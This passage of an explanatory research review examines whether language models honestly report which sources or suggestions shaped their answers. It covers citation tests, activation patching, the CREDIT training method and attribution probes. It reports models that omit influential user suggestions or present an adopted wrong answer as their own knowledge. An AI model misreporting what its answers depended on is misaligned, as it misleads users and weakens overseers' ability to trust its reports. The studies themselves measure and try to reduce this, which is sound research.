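Cohere's prompt may encourage this behaviour, because it has the model write the answer first without citations and then with them. The test also assumes that the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. If the model did use the phrase in the second run, citing it would be accurate. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require looking at the model's internal activity.

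In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*). In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

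They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, by checking how often the model cites the same passage without the added words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the added words − share citing it without them

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose only passages that the model cited, so the citation rate without the added words is 100%. With the added words, the rate is 79% to 90% if any citation of the passage counts, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of word matching without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also tried to match each citation to the original phrase, so their 55% may not have this flaw, but they had no control to confirm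 it.

For passages the model had not cited before, the control rate is zero by design. The results for those passages were:

| Question set | Source of the passages | Sentences tested | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

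These rates are far below 57%. Part of the difference is that Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared. But even if none of their other answers cited the altered passage, their rate would fall only to 36–40%, so the rest of the difference must come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words.

Some of the moved citations may also be defensible, because Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained the claim's words. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

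Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers makes citations more faithful. They tested three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The third agent, R-Search, was slightly worse than the original on all four question sets, and the difference was statistically significant on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

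The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, though they normally run their own searches. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an agent gets the full reward for a right answer even when its citation is wrong. This kind of training may reduce the number of wrong answers, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the citations on those that remain.

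### What the decision to cite depends on

Another approach is to look inside the model, as van Dort and Heuss (2026) did in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed its preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. This technique is called activation patching. Its score is:

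effect = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

An effect of 1 means that the copied activity fully restored the preference for citing.

One question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Activity at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model cited the document. The question was identical in both runs, so this activity apparently reflected the document's mention of Uganda. Activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut, such as matching names, that runs in parallel with producing the answer.

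They could also change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the relevant parts of the network by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. Weakening another set of parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. But these results come from one model answering simple questions from one short document. On harder questions with several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

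If the model relied only on matching names, it would give a wrong answer about Uganda the same citation as a right one. However, van Dort and Heuss also describe a correct answer word as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. It is therefore still unclear how often the model would cite the document alongside a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers with faithful citations

Abbas and colleagues changed dates and other numbers in the retrieved passages to induce wrong answers. When asked about the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer is wrong, but the citation is faithful because the answer came from the altered passages.

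When the four larger models repeated a planted value, they cited a passage containing it in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases. When they gave the original value from memory instead, they generally still cited a passage, even though no passage contained that value any more. If the original values were mostly right, then the wrong answers in this experiment had more faithful citations than the right ones. This result follows from the design, because a model could give the right date only by ignoring the passages, but it still shows that a wrong answer can have a faithful citation.

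Models follow a false source more often when the falsehood is believable. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The larger Qwen2.5-14B gave a more helpful response in about a quarter of its answers, repeating the source's false value but also giving the value from memory and flagging that the source seemed wrong.

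### CREDIT's removal test

Zhou and colleagues apply a removal test directly to what a model reports about its sources. They ask the question four more times without the information, both in their training method, CREDIT (October 2026), and in their evaluation of existing models. They count a user's suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer with the suggestion present but gives it at most once in the four tries without it.

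The prompt tells the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none". The overall score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the rates of omission and false attribution:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most suggestions make no difference. If 10% of them made a difference, a model that never credited any would be 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for a model that credits every suggestion or chooses at random.

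In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, some of them trivia and others about common misconceptions. Each question came once with a right suggestion and once with a wrong one. Results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
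| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely credited a suggestion even when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited most suggestions whether or not they had changed its answer, so its credit carried little information. GPT-5.5 did best but still failed to credit 45% of the suggestions that had changed its answer.

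These scores don't measure how easily a model is swayed. Suggestions influenced 126 of about 3,400 answers from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 396 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore had far fewer chances to omit a source, although it did so in a larger share of the answers that suggestions influenced.

The form of the information can also greatly affect how often a model credits it. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the answer appeared as an answer key in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the model credited 92% of the influential keys and made no false attributions. GPT-5 credited none of its influential answer keys, though there were only eight. A good score on one kind of source is therefore weak evidence about another, and training documents differ from a user's suggestion much more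 than an answer key does.

### Training a model to report what it depended on

CREDIT tries to improve these reports by training a model on its own responses with the final line corrected. The researchers apply the removal test to each response and rewrite only that line. If the information influenced the answer, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line is "none". The training covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

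Balanced accuracy for user suggestions rose in all four open models. The test set has 105 questions, and the larger set is the one on which the frontier models were tested:

| Model | Test set, before | Test set, after | Larger set, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

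The scores on the larger set are lower but still above those of every frontier model. The frontier models were given only instructions and no such training, so the comparison provides little evidence of what they could learn.

The improvement required the correct labels. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 after training on the same final lines assigned to the wrong examples. When it was trained to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line, which is what the user sees, stayed at 0.50. Spelling out the removal test in the instructions helped Qwen3-8B slightly but didn't help the other two models tested.

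A trained model could still be guessing whether the suggested answer influenced it, instead of detecting the influence. If a question is obscure, for example, the model probably wouldn't have known the answer without help. Zhou and colleagues found that a program given only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's report raised the AUC to 0.87, so the report contains some further information. They claim that the reports are more accurate, but not that the model observes its own workings.

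The trained model also failed to report some of the sources behind its wrong answers. In one case, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. Without the suggestion, Qwen3-8B correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. With it, the model answered "J.R. Ewing" and reported relying on nothing. In 32 of 50 omissions the team examined, the model presented an adopted answer as its own knowledge, and 18 of those 32 answers were wrong.

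Training transferred reasonably well to passages from FaithEval, a benchmark of texts that argue for wrong answers to science questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where it influenced the answer and 65% of cases where it didn't. After training, those rates were 86–92% and 21–38%, depending on the training run. But a model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting other kinds of information, which is a reason not to expect CREDIT to teach a model to name its training documents. Labels for that task would also require, for each document, a second model trained without it, as in the planted-fact experiments.

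### Agreement with a wrong source

A model's agreement with a source is much stronger evidence that it used the source when the answer is wrong. A model may have many ways to reach a right answer, so it could easily match the source without using it. But there are usually many possible wrong answers, and a model is unlikely to pick the source's by chance.

When untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with a suggestion, its answer depended on that suggestion far more often if the suggestion was wrong. The counts come from a set of 500 questions, excluding 38 on which the model's unaided performance was mixed or unclear. The model agreed with a right suggestion 427 times, and the suggestion was influential in 93 of those cases (22%). Wrong suggestions were influential in at least 95 cases. The published counts leave at most 16 cases in which the model agreed with a wrong suggestion but would have given that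 answer anyway, so at least 86% of the scored answers that agreed with a wrong suggestion depended on it.

A simple rule takes advantage of this by crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. Zhou and colleagues compared the rule with CREDIT on the larger question set, using balanced accuracy:

| Model | Right suggestions, CREDIT | Right suggestions, simple rule | Wrong suggestions, CREDIT | Wrong suggestions, simple rule |
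|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

When a suggestion is wrong, checking whether the answer matches it works better than asking the trained model. With the Qwen models, this check is only slightly better than chance for right suggestions. It does better with the DeepSeek model, which seldom answers correctly without the suggestion, so its correct answers usually depend on it.

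The high scores for wrong suggestions include many easy cases in which the model simply ignored the suggestion. A stricter comparison uses only answers that agree with it. The table below shows how often models credited the suggestion in those cases:

| Model | Right and influential | Right but not influential | Wrong and influential | Wrong but not influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 21% | 69% | 54% |
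| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 63% | 83% | 79% |
| The other nine frontier models | 13% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B before CREDIT | 5% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B after CREDIT | 60% | 18% | 78% | 42% |

In every row, models credit wrong suggestions more often than right ones, whether or not the suggestion was influential. When the answer is wrong, they are therefore less likely to omit an influential suggestion and more likely to credit one that was not influential. These effects partly cancel out. Balanced accuracy calculated from the table falls from about 0.65 for right suggestions to 0.58 for wrong ones with GPT-5.5, and from 0.71 to 0.68 with the trained Qwen3-8B, but rises from 0.54 to 0.58 for the nine other frontier models. These differences are uncertain because few answers agreed with a wrong suggestion that was not influential. They do not clearly show that the reports are more faithful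 for right answers than for wrong ones.

The 86% figure does not apply to a match found in a training corpus. Zhou and colleagues chose one suggestion in advance and then checked whether the model repeated it. Someone searching a corpus starts with the answer and looks through trillions of words for a match, so finding one is much less surprising.

The rule can also miss wrong answers that depend on a suggestion. On 341 questions that Qwen3-8B normally answered correctly, the model gave a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion 64 times, but the rule classified the suggestion as influential in only 37 of those cases. The other 27 may include ordinary mistakes, missing answers, and cases in which the suggestion pushed the model towards a third answer, which the rule always classifies as not influential.

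### When removing a source changes nothing

A removal test can also miss a source the model used if other sources state the same fact. For example, many pages say that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Abbas and colleagues compared ways of predicting whether a claim came from memory or from the passages given to the model. Deleting each passage in turn and recording the largest fall in the claim's probability gave an average AUC of only 0.61. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value when it had all the passages and when it had none gave 0.79.

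Even the better method mostly detects whether the model already knew the fact, but a model can know a fact and still take its answer from a source. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it could produce the original value without any passages.

Changing the source can also give misleading results if the change is incomplete. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team altered the passages but not their titles, so some answers that seemed to come from memory could have come from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". For Qwen2.5-7B, correcting this and excluding questions that contained the value reduced the apparent share of memory-based answers from 18.7% to 8.2%.

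Zhou and colleagues add that repeated tests require many extra answers when there are several sources. Their rule requires eight for two sources, and sources that matter only in combination require further tests. Their classification also describes what a model usually does. A particular answer may have drawn on a suggestion even if the model usually gives the same answer without it.

### Reading the source from internal activity

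In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) try to identify the source of an answer without asking the model again. They train a probe, a small program that classifies a model's internal activity, to detect whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text.

The probe needs examples whose source is known, so the team built a dataset, AttriWiki. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, selected up to three names from each, and tested in three ways whether the model could recall each name without seeing it. If the model passed any test, they removed the name from the passage, which left memory as the only source. If it failed all three, they left the name in, so the model had to read it from the passage. They then added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the name.

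The best probes, which used the model's internal activity at the end of the name, reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories, memory and context. A simpler probe that reads the first word of the answer scored 0.91 to 0.92. The team used this probe to study errors because it doesn't require the expected name to appear.

Part of the score may come from the wording of the examples. Programs that saw only the text, not the model's activity, scored 0.65 to 0.67. The names a model knows tend to be more famous, and the passages about them use somewhat different language. To test whether the probe was just detecting repeated words, the team also placed the right answer in an unrelated passage. Accuracy fell to 72% for the simpler probe and to 54%, close to guessing, for a more complex one. In another test, where the model knew the fact and the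 passage was irrelevant, the probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory, so it doesn't merely detect that a passage is present.

Brink and colleagues then checked whether the model made more errors when it used the wrong source. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, using the passage instead of memory raised the risk of error by up to about 70%. When the passage contained the fact and the model didn't know it, using memory instead of the passage raised the risk by only about 30%.

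Many errors nevertheless occurred when the model used the right source. The team doesn't publish the number of answers in each category, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model uses the right source for 900 answers and gets 20% of them wrong, and uses the wrong source for another 100 and gets 34% wrong, a 70% higher error rate. It would make 180 errors with the right source and 34 with the wrong one, so 84% of its errors would still come from answers that used the right source. Knowing which source the model used is therefore evidence about whether an answer is wrong, but not proof.

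The probe also can't identify which training document the model used, because it treats everything the model learned in training as one source. It has no category for guesses either. Suppose the model in the constructed example were given no passage and answered that Lora Johnston works at Campari Group. The probe could at best classify the answer as coming from memory, whether the model had garbled her document, repeated a false one, or guessed.
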